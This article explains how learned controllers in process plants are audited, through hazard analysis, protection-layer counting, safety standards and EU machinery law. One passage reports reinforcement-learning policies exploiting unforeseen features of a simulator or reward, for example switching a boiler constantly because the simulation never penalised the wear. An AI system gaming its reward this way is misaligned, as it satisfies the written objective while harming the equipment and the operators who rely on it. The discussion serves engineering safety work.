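# Lessons from interpreting learned controllers in industrial manufacturing and process control

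## Learned controllers, plant protection and what an audit has to show

Industrial process control is the practice of holding a plant's temperatures, pressures, levels and flows near their intended values while feedstock, weather and equipment vary. Traditionally, engineers have written the control rules. A learned controller gets its rule from training, on recorded data or in a simulator. This rule, called a policy, determines which actions the controller takes in response to measurements. In much recent work the policy is a neural network, and a reader can infer almost nothing about its behaviour from its numerical weights. Plants also use neural networks to forecast breakdowns and inspect products. An auditor of any of these models has to establish whether it is fit for its particular place in the plant, which depends heavily on the equipment around it.

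### A distillation column and its safeguards

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Feed enters near the middle. A reboiler at the bottom boils part of the liquid, vapour rises through a stack of trays, and a condenser at the top turns it back into liquid, some of which returns to the column as reflux. The lighter component collects at the top and the heavier one at the bottom. *The dos and don'ts of distillation column control* (Skogestad, 2006) lists five flows that can be adjusted in a standard two-product column with a given feed rate: the reflux, the vapour from the reboiler, the two products, and the vapour going to the condenser.

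The column drifts without feedback. The liquid levels in the condenser and reboiler keep rising or falling whenever inflow and outflow differ, so each needs its own control loop, and so does the pressure. Even with these loops, the boundary between light and heavy material drifts up or down until the wrong component comes out at one end. Skogestad's remedy is a fast loop that holds one temperature inside the column steady, since that temperature shows roughly where the boundary lies.

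Loops like these are the home ground of the PID controller, the standard industrial feedback rule. If e(t) is the gap between the desired value (the setpoint) and the measurement, the controller's output is

u(t) = K_P · e(t) + K_I · ∫ e dt + K_D · de/dt

The first term of a PID controller reacts to the present error, the second to accumulated error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes a constant for each term. PID control has a long record and a large body of theory, but it does not normally guarantee the best possible operation, as Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control*.

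A slower layer above adjusts the setpoints of the loops below. Skogestad's *Distillation control* describes a hierarchy in which PID loops control pressure, levels and temperature, and model predictive control handles product composition. Model predictive control uses an explicit model of the plant to predict the effects of a series of actions, picks the series with the lowest cost that respects the constraints, and repeats the calculation as new measurements arrive. The cost is typically that of feed and energy minus the value of the products. If a buyer accepts methanol with at most 2% water, the column is most profitable when the methanol contains the full 2%. An economic optimiser therefore operates at the purity limit, and any safety margin reduces profit. Optimising a learned controller in the same layer also pushes it towards the limits.

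Operators watch all this from a control room, where alarms alert them to deviations that need timely action. Guidance on control systems from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) puts the chance that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm at about one in ten, or one in a hundred with exceptional care over design and training. Other safeguards act automatically. An interlock is simple, separate logic that stops or blocks equipment when a measurement crosses a limit. A safety instrumented system has dedicated sensors, logic and valves that bring the plant to a safe state. Engineers grade its functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, according to how rarely they may fail dangerously. Each independent safeguard counts as a protection layer. HSE wants protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the control system, because a fault in a shared sensor or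 power supply could disable both.

One column at BP's Texas City refinery had too few of these safeguards, and some of those it had did not work. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructed the accident in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007). The column was 170 feet tall, but its level transmitter covered only a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet. One high-level alarm was set to sound at 7.6 feet and a second, separately wired, at 7.9 feet. The column had no automatic feed cutoff. During a startup on 23 March 2005, the first alarm sounded but the second did not. Operators then pumped in liquid for more than three hours without taking any out. By 1:04 p.m. the liquid had reached 158 feet, but the transmitter's reading had been falling all morning and was now 7.9 feet. Ten minutes later, liquid spilled into the overhead pipe and the relief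 valves opened. Flammable liquid shot from a vent stack and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

No learned controller was involved in this disaster, which the CSB traced to failings throughout the company. But a neural network connected to that transmitter would have received the same false level reading, and an auditor who studied only the network could not have detected the error.

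### Three jobs for neural models, and how each fails

*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, published by the US and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners, sorts AI uses by their level in the plant. Plants typically use predictive models near the equipment, on sensor data and maintenance records, and language models in the business offices. The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

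Control is the job with the most direct physical consequences, because the model's output moves a valve or a setpoint. A bad policy can push a reactor past its temperature limit, produce material no customer will accept, or issue commands the equipment cannot carry out. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) lists all three as risks of putting unconstrained policies on physical systems. A bad policy can also do slower damage, for instance by switching an engine on and off until it wears out.

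In predictive maintenance, a model estimates how much useful life a machine has left, and a maintenance crew usually acts on the forecast. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe a fictional case in which a model is meant to warn of generator failures 30 days ahead. They warn that staff may replace good equipment too early. A missed warning is more dangerous, because the generator may fail while running.

Inspection models judge whether a product, such as a weld, is sound, and anomaly detection models judge whether a signal, such as a vibration, is abnormal. A miss sends a defective part to a customer or lets a fault grow. A false alarm may stop the line unnecessarily, and repeated false alarms make operators less attentive, which weakens another safeguard. All three kinds of model can drift, meaning they become less reliable because the plant or its data has changed since training. A new supplier or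 a change to the production process may be enough to cause this.

### Training a policy in a simulator

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Bloor and colleagues illustrate it with a grid whose squares represent combinations of temperature and concentration. The controller observes which square the process is in (the state) and chooses an action, such as high coolant flow. From medium temperature, that action moves the process to low temperature 90% of the time, and a disturbance leaves it at medium the other 10%. Each step brings a reward or penalty that depends on how close the process is to its target and how much energy it used. Over many attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions with better long-run results more likely. The trained policy provides an action for every square, which is more useful than a fixed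 list of actions because the process does not always move as intended.

Here, "long-run" usually means that the algorithm maximises the discounted return R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where R₁ is the next reward and γ is a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards. The choice of γ is easy to overlook but can change behaviour a great deal. A controller that acts every three minutes takes 480 steps a day, so a saving one day ahead counts for less than 1% of its value if γ is 0.99, but about 62% if γ is 0.999.

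Early in training, the policy tries actions more or less at random, which no plant manager would allow on a live column, so most training happens in a simulator. The algorithm optimises the written reward in that simulator, without information about what the engineers meant by the reward or how the real plant differs from the model. If frequent switching does no harm to a simulated boiler, a policy that switches it every three minutes may score very well. According to *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (2025), a benchmark study of industrial control, agents may exploit such unforeseen features of a simulation or reward, and checking whether a reward leads to a sensible policy often takes a long time.

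*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) measures both problems on a heating network at a research factory in Darmstadt. The network has two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to make heat and electricity, plus a boiler and heat storage. The paper compares a learned controller with the existing rule-based one over 90 simulated days and then three days on the real system.

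| Measure | Simulation, rule-based | Simulation, learned | Real system, rule-based | Real system, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target supply temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean running time per start (h) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| Total reward (higher is better) | −1839 | −1345 | −95 | −297 |

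The simulation columns show why the reward needs an audit. The learned controller earned a clearly better total, but its heat and power units ran for only 4.4 hours at a stretch, compared with 15.6 under the old rules, and shorter runs mean more wear. The manufacturer's minimum is three hours, so the result was permissible. Whether the better total justified the wear depends on how many cents a start is worth, which the engineers had to decide when they weighted the reward. The policy also kept switching the storage between charging and discharging and left one of the two heat and power units off entirely. It did not use the storage to exploit swings in electricity prices, which was one of the attractions of having it. Lademann and colleagues attribute this to missing forecasts, the reward weights and delayed returns, and a discount factor that gave the future too little weight.

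On the real system the cost advantage disappeared and the heat supply got worse. The trial lasted only three days at one research site, and the two controllers started from different storage temperatures, so the 0.3-cent difference in cost is weak evidence. Those limitations are less likely to explain the temperature shortfall, which was more than three times the old controller's. The team had calibrated the simulator on real data, and in a two-day check it came within 6% of measured electrical energy and 5% of measured gas. But several calibrated parameters had ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, which suggests an error in the model or the measurements. An auditor could have seen that before the trial. As a safeguard outside the policy, the rule-based controller took over if the temperature in the buffer storage left its limits, and stayed in control until the temperature returned.

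### How far plants have adopted it

Process engineers have tried reinforcement learning on reactors, crystallisers, distillation and supply chains, mostly in simulation. Bloor and colleagues find a "persistent gap" between those studies and industrial deployment. Exceptions include the control of a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials plant in Japan. Yet in *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks*, Braniff and Tian (2026) say that chemical process control has not widely adopted the method, and name safety and interpretability as the main barriers.

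Learned controllers also need a lot of data. Devarakonda and colleagues describe an algorithm that tuned a PID controller on a physical tank system. It gave better control than a commercial auto-tuner but took 30 to 50 minutes, compared with about ten for the commercial product. That tuning time is tolerable for a tank but much less so for a column that takes hours to settle. The same review lists two other problems, poor generalisation to new conditions and process states that the sensors cannot fully observe.

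Bloor and colleagues distinguish hard safety, which means respecting a limit at every time step, from statistical safety, which means respecting it on average or with a stated probability. Process plants typically need hard safety, during training as well as afterwards, but standard constrained reinforcement learning mainly provides statistical safety for the finished policy. For example, a guarantee that the temperature stays within bounds with probability 99.9% at each step still permits a violation about every two days if there are 480 steps a day.

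The control methods already in place are also hard to outperform. On a simulated chemical reactor, Braniff and Tian measured a cumulative cost of 1.77 for nonlinear model predictive control and 4.40 for the best of four standard reinforcement learning algorithms. On a simulated extraction column, the figures were 43 and 2,148. The comparison favours predictive control because it used a perfect, noise-free model, which is not available for any real plant. Their own method, which starts training from a policy that reproduces a simpler predictive controller, came close to nonlinear predictive control in both cases (1.79 and 57). This fits the role Bloor and colleagues foresee for learned policies in well-understood plants, which is to choose setpoints while proven controllers underneath keep the process stable.

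### What an audit can establish

An audit of a learned controller may answer three separate questions, and evidence on one is often mistaken for evidence on another.

Interpretability methods are used to find what the model responds to. For the column, an auditor might find that the reflux command follows a tray temperature closely and hardly changes with the feed rate. An engineer can compare that with the physics and may spot a policy that works for a bad reason. These methods don't establish limits on what the policy will do in a state nobody examined.

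Verification uses mathematical proof to establish what the model can never do within stated limits. For example, it can prove that for every combination of temperature and pressure in a given range, the network never commands more than a certain heat input. Such a proof covers cases no test would reach, but its value depends on the stated range and the measurements. At Texas City, the transmitter showed a plausible level inside its normal span, so a proof about a network's response to that reading could have been valid while the column overfilled.

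Testing and operating records show how the model has behaved. Of the three kinds of evidence, only these records include the real valves and sensors, but they are slow to accumulate. HSE does not allow anyone to claim a dangerous failure rate below one in 100,000 hours, about eleven years, for a control system that is not built as a safety system. A three-day trial covers only 72 of the hours needed to observe such a rate. A good record from months of normal running is also weak evidence of how the model will behave during startup. CSB reports that Amoco, the refinery's earlier owner, analysed 15 years of operations and concluded that incidents were ten times more likely during startup than in normal running.

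It would be useful for an auditor to score a new policy on the plant's old logs. The standard technique reweights each logged episode by how likely the new policy was to take the same actions, relative to the old controller. But most industrial controllers are deterministic, meaning they always give the same action in the same state. Bloor and colleagues point out that if the new policy would have acted differently, the episode gets a weight of zero and contributes nothing. The logs therefore provide no evidence about the decisions where the new controller differs from the old one.

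This work is relevant to people who oversee general AI systems, such as language-model agents that take on open-ended tasks, because developers train many of those systems with reinforcement learning too. The rewards can miss what the designers wanted, and the training environments can differ from the world outside. These problems are easier to study in a plant, which has a limited number of measurements and actions, operating limits in degrees and pounds per square inch, and separate equipment that can shut the process down regardless of what the network does. An auditing method that fails under those conditions will probably fail on a general agent, but one that succeeds may depend on those conditions and not work elsewhere.

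## Analysing hazards and deciding what the learned component may do

Before studying the network, an auditor needs to work out what can go wrong in the plant and which equipment would stop it, because a policy that is tolerable behind two independent safeguards may be unacceptable behind one. The results also show whether the learned component belongs in normal control or in a safety function, and how far its commands may go. In the European Union, a manufacturer who puts machine learning inside a machine's safety function may have extra legal duties.

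### Listing the deviations

Process companies usually list hazards with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method that engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed in the 1960s. A team of designers, operators and maintenance staff divides the plant into sections and writes down what each section should do, for example "hold two metres of liquid in the base of the column". The team then combines parameters (flow, level, pressure, temperature) with guide words (no, more, less, reverse, late) to get deviations such as "more level" or "no flow". For each deviation that could physically happen, the team records the causes, the consequences, the existing safeguards and any changes needed.

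A PID loop suits this method because its formula shows how it will respond to a bad reading. If the level transmitter sticks at a low value, a loop that controls the outflow will close the outlet valve, and the integral term will hold it closed for as long as the reading stays low. Nobody can work out by hand how a learned policy that sets three outputs from 30 measurements will respond to the same fault. The team has to simulate the fault and observe the policy's response, and the result holds only for the operating states they tested.

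For a column whose learned controller sets the reflux, the reboiler heat and the bottom outflow, part of the worksheet might look like this:

| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard outside the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More level in the column base | Level transmitter reads low, so the policy cuts the outflow | Liquid fills the column and enters the overhead pipe | High-level trip with its own sensor, which closes the feed valve |
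| More heat to the reboiler | Unusual feed takes the policy outside its training data | Pressure rises | High-pressure trip on the steam valve; relief valve |
| No change in any output | The computer running the policy hangs | The column drifts away from its targets | Watchdog timer that returns control to the PID loops |
| Less reflux and more heat together | One bad temperature reading affects both outputs | The column overheats faster than either change alone would cause | High-temperature trip with its own sensor |

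The first row resembles the Texas City accident, where a false level reading misled the operators and nothing cut off the feed. The last row departs from ordinary practice, in which HAZOP teams mostly consider deviations one at a time because two unrelated faults rarely coincide. That reasoning fails for a policy with several outputs, since one bad reading can change them all at once.

The team also has to analyse startup, shutdown and maintenance separately. It may decide to leave the policy off during startup, which is a simple way to deal with states that the training data barely covers.

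### Counting the protection layers

A HAZOP produces a list of accidents without saying how likely each one is. Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) takes one cause and one consequence from the list and makes a rough estimate:

accidents per year = F × P₁ × P₂ × …

Here F is the number of times a year the initiating failure happens, and each P is the probability that a protection layer fails when the plant needs it. Suppose the column's level control fails 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. Operators fail to respond correctly to the high-level alarm one time in ten, which is HSE's ordinary figure. An automatic trip on the feed valve fails one time in 100. The estimate is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year, or one in 10,000 years.

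The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the alarm uses the controller's level sensor, and that sensor sticks at a low value, the controller overfills the column and the alarm stays silent. The alarm then can't be counted as protection, and the estimate rises tenfold to 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year. If the trip uses the same sensor too, the estimate is 0.1 a year, or an accident every ten years.

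A tenfold rise is the worst case, because some control failures have other causes, such as a jammed valve, and the alarm can still work for those. If the sensor causes 30% of the control failures, the alarm fails in all of those cases and in a tenth of the other 70%. That is 37% overall, which makes the estimate 0.00037. Analysts normally give the shared alarm no credit, because they seldom know the sensor's share of the failures with any confidence.

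The trip's figure corresponds to a safety integrity level. For safety functions that the plant needs no more than once a year, the bands are:

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A trip that fails one time in 100 is at the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Engineers often start from a target accident rate and calculate how reliable the trip must be. If the company tolerates this accident 0.00001 times a year, the trip may fail at most one time in 1,000 with an independent alarm in place, which is the strictest limit of SIL 2. Without the alarm, it may fail at most one time in 10,000, which is the strictest limit of SIL 3. A separate sensor for the alarm is likely to be much cheaper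 than a SIL 3 trip.

Like HSE, IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, lets an analyst claim at best one dangerous failure of the control system every 100,000 hours. That is about 0.088 failures a year, so the 0.1 in the example is close to the lowest rate allowed. An analyst who wrote 0.01 for a learned controller because it did well in simulation would be breaking the standard. When ordinary control serves as a protection layer against some other failure, the standard also caps the risk reduction credited to it at a factor of ten.

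But 0.1 is still an assumption for a learned controller, and it may be too low. Engineers know roughly how often transmitters stick and valves jam. A policy can also fail with every instrument working, by choosing a bad action in an unfamiliar state, and engineers have no comparable experience for estimating how often that happens. An economic optimiser that runs close to its limits might push the column into the alarm once a year. The estimate is then 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, the same as for losing the alarm. Above one demand a year, IEC 61511 rates the trip by failures per hour instead of probability of failure on demand.

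A learned controller can also remove protection layers that the plant used to have. Suppose the hazard analysis credited a separate pressure loop with cutting the steam when level control went wrong. If the policy takes over both jobs, one fault can disable both, so the pressure loop can no longer be credited as a separate layer. An auditor should therefore recount the layers after the controller changes, even if the hardware stays the same.

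### In normal control or in a safety function

In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a learned component's failures count as initiating events if it is used in normal control, and the analysis assumes that they will happen. If the component is part of a safety function, it counts as one of the protection layers, and somebody has to defend a figure for how often it fails when needed.

French standards experts, including members from industry, research bodies and the labour ministry, work through three cases in UNM's *Guide pratique sur la notion d’IA* (2025). In the first, a neural network chooses where a robot should grip parts in a bin. It has no access to the robot's speed, acceleration or range of movement, so operators need the same protection as around a similar robot without AI. In the second, a camera system on a construction vehicle tells people from objects and warns the driver.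 UNM does not class it as a safety function, and it is not connected to the vehicle's safety equipment. However, the driver may rely on it and pay less attention, so the manufacturer has to repeat the risk analysis. The third is a table saw whose blade drops out of the way when a camera detects a hand nearby. Failing to detect a hand directly raises the risk of injury, so this is a safety function even though the saw has other guards.

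UNM included the saw only as an illustration. In 2025 its experts knew of no AI application that performed a safety function validated by proven methods. The obstacle is in the standards for machine controls, such as ISO 13849-1, which calls for developers to control software from specification through to verification. Nobody can yet do this for machine learning. The standard allows some black-box testing of programs, but the test procedures require complete control over the environmental conditions and the test specification. A 2025 article in DGUV Forum, the magazine of the German accident insurers, likewise describes a rigorous safety proof for AI in machine protection as impossible with classical methods. One principle of DGUV, the insurers' umbrella body, is that AI assistance systems can support people but cannot count as a safety function.

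These arguments concern the credit a hazard analysis can give such a device, and don't rule out using it. If no conventional sensor can tell a hand from a plank, a camera that can usually do so may prevent injuries, and the designer can install it without giving it any credit. The case for installing one is weaker in a process plant, where ordinary instruments already measure the level, pressure and temperature needed for a trip. There, a learned component belongs in normal control unless someone can identify a hazard that conventional instruments miss.

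### Classes, usage levels and stages in ISO/IEC TR 5469

The main international document on this subject is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024). It is a technical report, so it gives guidance, not requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help engineers develop safety functions.

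TR 5469 sorts AI technology in two ways. The class depends on whether existing functional safety standards can deal with the technology. They can for class I. For class II they fall short, but developers can identify extra methods to fill the gap. For class III no adequate set of methods is known. The usage level depends on the technology's role:

| Usage level | Role of the AI technology |
|---|---|
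| A1, A2 | Runs inside the safety-related system, with automatic decisions (A1) or without them (A2) |
| B1, B2 | Serves only as a tool for developing the safety-related system, with the same split |
| C | Sits outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Has no effect on the safety function, because the designers have separated the two |

UNM recommends conventional risk reduction at level D. At every other level, it recommends applying the existing methods to class I, adapting them for class II, and keeping class III out of the machine.

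Level C is a better fit than level D for a learned controller that only chooses setpoints if it makes the trip operate more often, because it then affects the safety function indirectly. The class is harder to judge. ISO/IEC's introduction contrasts models built on a known scientific relationship, which can be transparent and complete enough to show compliance, with models of phenomena too complex to explain scientifically. A short formula relating tray temperature to composition could be in class I. A large network trained by trial and error is at best in class II, and an auditor should ask its developer which extra methods justify that class.

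For technology that cannot meet the existing standards directly, TR 5469 proposes a three-stage realization principle: acquiring data, extracting knowledge from it (training), and processing new inputs to produce outputs. At each stage, developers name the properties they need, choose methods to achieve them and derive acceptance criteria. For a model that predicts flooding in a column, the data criterion might be a minimum number of flooding episodes, including some from startup. The training criterion might be a maximum share of missed floods on episodes the model has not seen, and the operation criterion might be an answer within two seconds on the plant's own computer. Dividing the work this way helps an auditor find the source of a failure. For example, if the model misses floods during startup because the data contains no startups, the auditor can trace the failure to the data stage,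 where it has to be fixed.

TR 5469 discusses transparency as one of the properties that affect risk, but its note on explainable AI, at the end of the chapter on verification and validation, is less than a page long. That is reasonable for a safety standard because an explanation cannot supply the failure probability needed to count layers of protection, although it can help engineers find a fault in the model before they rely on it.

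The successor is a series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to BSI, Britain's standards body, a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is drafting it. It keeps the same three areas of application and adds general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. The volume of worked examples is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Its latest recorded milestone is the end of voting and comments on a committee draft on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change, so a supplier cannot yet offer compliance with it as evidence.

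### Limiting outputs and falling back

TR 5469 describes two architectures for containing an AI component. In one, a supervision function applies constraints to keep the system's behaviour within safe limits. In the other, a detection mechanism switches from the AI component to something else when it finds a problem. Both are familiar to control engineers, and a plant can use them together.

The simplest constraint is a filter between the policy and the valve. If the policy requests a position v, the valve is now at u, and r is the largest change allowed in one step, the filter first limits the change and then the range:

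w = min(max(v, u − r), u + r)

new position = min(max(w, lowest allowed), highest allowed)

A filter might keep a steam valve between 20% and 60% open and limit changes to two percentage points every three minutes. If the valve is 40% open and the policy suddenly requests 100%, the valve takes ten steps, or half an hour, to reach 60% and stop, which gives operators that long to notice. The filter would also slow an emergency cut in steam, so engineers may allow faster movement in the safe direction.

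Filters like this check each output separately, so they can miss dangerous combinations. For example, 60% steam may be safe with plenty of reflux but dangerous with very little. Engineers can lower the steam ceiling as the reflux falls, but the limit then depends on a flow measurement that may be wrong. The filter should run in the conventional control system, where the policy cannot change its settings. If it runs on the same computer as the policy, one crash or bad software update can disable both. The policy should also train with the same limits in the simulator. Otherwise the actual valve positions will differ from its outputs in ways it never encountered in training.

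A fallback controller needs a trigger, a method of transfer and a condition for handing control back. In the Darmstadt trial, limits on the storage temperature served as both trigger and return condition. The trigger must come early enough for the fallback controller to recover, which engineers can test in simulation by starting that controller from the worst permitted state. For a smooth transfer, they set the PID controller's integral term so that the controller's first output matches the current valve position. They usually also leave a gap between the two thresholds so that the controllers don't alternate every few minutes. For example, the fallback controller might take over at 90°C and hand control back below 85°C.

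A fallback controller that reads the same stuck sensor will make the same mistake, so it gets no credit for sensor faults in a layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Because it is ordinary control, it can be credited with reducing the risk from anything else by at most a factor of ten. The separate trip still has to provide most of the risk reduction.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Some of these choices have legal consequences for machines on the European market. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to the *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy.

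The European Union's *Consolidated text* (2026) of the regulation defines machinery essentially as a set of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system and a specific application. A distillation column has no moving parts of its own, but compressors, presses, robots and packaging lines fit the definition. The regulation also covers safety components sold separately, including software. A company that builds a machine for its own use counts as the manufacturer, so a factory that trains its own safety model takes on the manufacturer's duties.

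The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. Annex I, Part A lists six categories of product that always need assessment by an independent body, and two of them concern machine learning. Point 5 covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. Point 6 covers machines with such systems built in, if those systems have not been placed on the market separately. In that case, only the system needs the assessment. *Regulierte Intelligenz* (Gorenflos López, 2025), a presentation for the German machine builders' association VDMA, describes the three permitted assessment routes. The independent body can examine a sample of the design, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check each unit.

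Several of the EU safety requirements in Annex III match the engineering steps above. Manufacturers must set the limits of safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. If a control system has self-evolving behaviour or logic and can operate with varying levels of autonomy, it must not take the machine beyond its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Software-based safety systems of this kind must also allow data on their safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the data must be kept for a year. Where relevant, machines with self-evolving behaviour must give operators a comprehensible explanation of what they are going to do and why. This requirement appears under ergonomics, and the regulation sets no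 test for whether the stated reason is the real one.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

Until July 2026, machinery with high-risk AI was due to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's general AI Act. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July and moved machinery to a different section of the AI Act's annex, so the Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply to machinery directly. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight, logging and incident reporting. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery-specific standards exist, a manufacturer can rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act.

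This leaves a gap of up to 18 months in which the Machinery Regulation applies without the new AI requirements, though its existing safety requirements still apply. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that studies occupational risks, describes the change as a reorganisation of duties whose effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

The amendment also redefined "safety component" for the AI Act. AI used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, automation or quality control, with no bearing on safety, does not count as a safety component. But under a further provision, any AI system whose failure "would endanger health and safety" does count. A learned policy that saves steam looks like performance optimisation, but whether its failure would endanger anyone depends on the hazard analysis. The provision does not specify whether that analysis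 should count the interlocks and trips that would normally stop an accident, so a manufacturer who wants to use the exemption should be able to show the results both with and without them.

Being a safety component is one of two conditions for high-risk status. The product must also belong to a category that requires third-party assessment. The UK memorandum published by the Department for the Economy includes categories where manufacturers can avoid that assessment by following harmonised standards. The UK government expects relatively few machines to meet both conditions at present.

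### Does a frozen model count as self-evolving?

Most industrial models stop learning before they go into service. Engineers train the network, fix its weights and install it. The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", and specialists disagree about whether it includes these frozen models. The 2026 amendment left the phrase as it was. The consequences differ by product:

| Product containing a frozen network | If frozen models count | If they do not |
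|---|---|---|
| Safety software sold separately | Independent assessment always | No independent assessment required for the software |
| Protective device that detects people | Independent assessment always | Manufacturer may assess it alone if it follows a harmonised standard that covers the requirements |
| Setpoint optimiser with no safety function | No extra assessment | No extra assessment |

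The second row may make little difference in practice for now, because a manufacturer can follow a harmonised standard only if a suitable one exists. According to a German text published by idw, a science news service, the lack of harmonised standards means more AI systems have to go through third-party assessment, and many experts want the term "self-evolving" clarified.

The case for excluding frozen models rests mainly on recital 55 of the European Union's 2023 text. Under this recital, the rules on third-party assessment should not cover software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to execute certain automated functions. *Die neue Maschinen Verordnung* (2026), a presentation from the Austrian metal industry's association, Metalltechnische Industrie, cites the recital and concludes that fully trained AI falls outside points 5 and 6. The binding text gives this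 reading some support, because under Annex III manufacturers must consider hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its life, which implies changes after the sale.

The testing company Intertek takes the opposite view in *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025). It counts any behaviour that came from learning, whenever the learning took place, including that of a policy frozen after reinforcement learning. Part of its argument is that a frozen network can respond to patterns it has not seen before, but this is weak support because a PID controller also responds to readings it has never received. Recital 54 offers better support. It justifies independent assessment by citing data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and a frozen network can depend on its data and be just as opaque as one that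 is still learning. Recital 55 excludes software that cannot learn and that someone has programmed only for certain functions, but it is debatable whether anyone "programmed" a trained network.

UNM also includes frozen models, since its guide interprets AI in the regulation as a previously trained model operating in a machine's control system. The guide states that a model cannot train and operate at the same time. Some systems do update themselves in operation, however, so a narrower reading that limits the rule to models that learn while operating would still cover those systems. It would cover nothing only if the guide's statement were always true.

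The Austrian association represents companies that would pay for assessments, and Intertek sells testing and assurance, so both have an interest in the answer. On balance, the wording favours excluding frozen models, while the reasons given in the recitals favour including them. Recitals can guide a court's interpretation but do not bind it. Gorenflos López points out that there are many gradations between software that cannot learn and a system that learns freely. With periodic retraining, for example, each version is frozen but the product keeps changing.

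The Commission is preparing a guide that may settle the question in practice, though it will not be legally binding. *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page by the consultancy IBF Solutions last updated on 11 November 2026, reports that an expert group approved the first chapters on 5 November. These chapters cover cybersecurity and control systems, restraint systems, vibration and overhead power lines. The drafting group had not yet fully approved the text on AI safety functions.

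Until the guide appears, a manufacturer with a frozen model in a safety function can plan for independent assessment, or ask an assessment body for a written opinion before finalising the design. Using the model only for normal control, and leaving the safety function to a conventional trip, avoids the question of whether points 5 and 6 cover the model, because they apply only to systems that ensure safety functions.

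## Choosing a controller whose rules people can read

Once the hazard analysis has put a learned component in normal control and limited its outputs, the designers must choose the form of its policy. They can train a neural network and try to explain it afterwards, or they can restrict training to policies an engineer can read, such as a formula, a recipe or a short list of if-then rules. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers and counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that train a readable copy of an opaque one.

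When a formula runs the plant, an engineer who reads it is reading the controller itself. The same is true of a readable copy of a neural network if the copy replaces the network, and engineers can then test the copy directly without considering the network. If the network still runs the plant and the copy only explains it, every disagreement between them is an error in the explanation. SHAP scores, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output, also describe a network that still runs the plant.

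### A one-line formula for a reactor

The Chylla-Haase reactor is a standard test problem in which a stirred tank turns monomer into polymer. The controller has to warm the tank at the start and cool it later, when the reaction gives off heat. In *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor*, Hein and Labisch (2021) used a simulated version that their employer, Siemens, offers as a template for its control system. Normally the operator's temperature setpoint goes straight to a PID loop. They kept the loop and searched for a formula that would adjust the setpoint before it reached the loop.

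The team simulated 100 batches, changing the loop's setpoint once in each at a random time, and trained a neural network on the records to predict the reactor's next states. They then used genetic programming to search for a control formula. The program started with 500 random formulas built from the four arithmetic operations, the measurements, and past values up to 50 seconds old. It used the neural model to score each formula by how far the reactor strayed from the operator's setpoint over ten steps of ten seconds. The best-scoring formulas swapped pieces with each other, and some of their constants changed slightly at random. After 100 rounds, the program returned the best formula at each level of complexity. Formulas above a complexity of about ten scored hardly any better, and the team chose one with a complexity of nine after discussion with process experts.

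The published formula uses scaled variables. Converted to kelvin and rearranged, it is

new setpoint = S + (S − T) − (T − T₃₀) − 6.47

where S is the operator's setpoint, T the present reactor temperature and T₃₀ the temperature 30 seconds ago. A control engineer will recognise most of this. The first bracket reacts to the present error and the second slows the reactor down when it is already heating up, as in the first and last terms of a PID controller.

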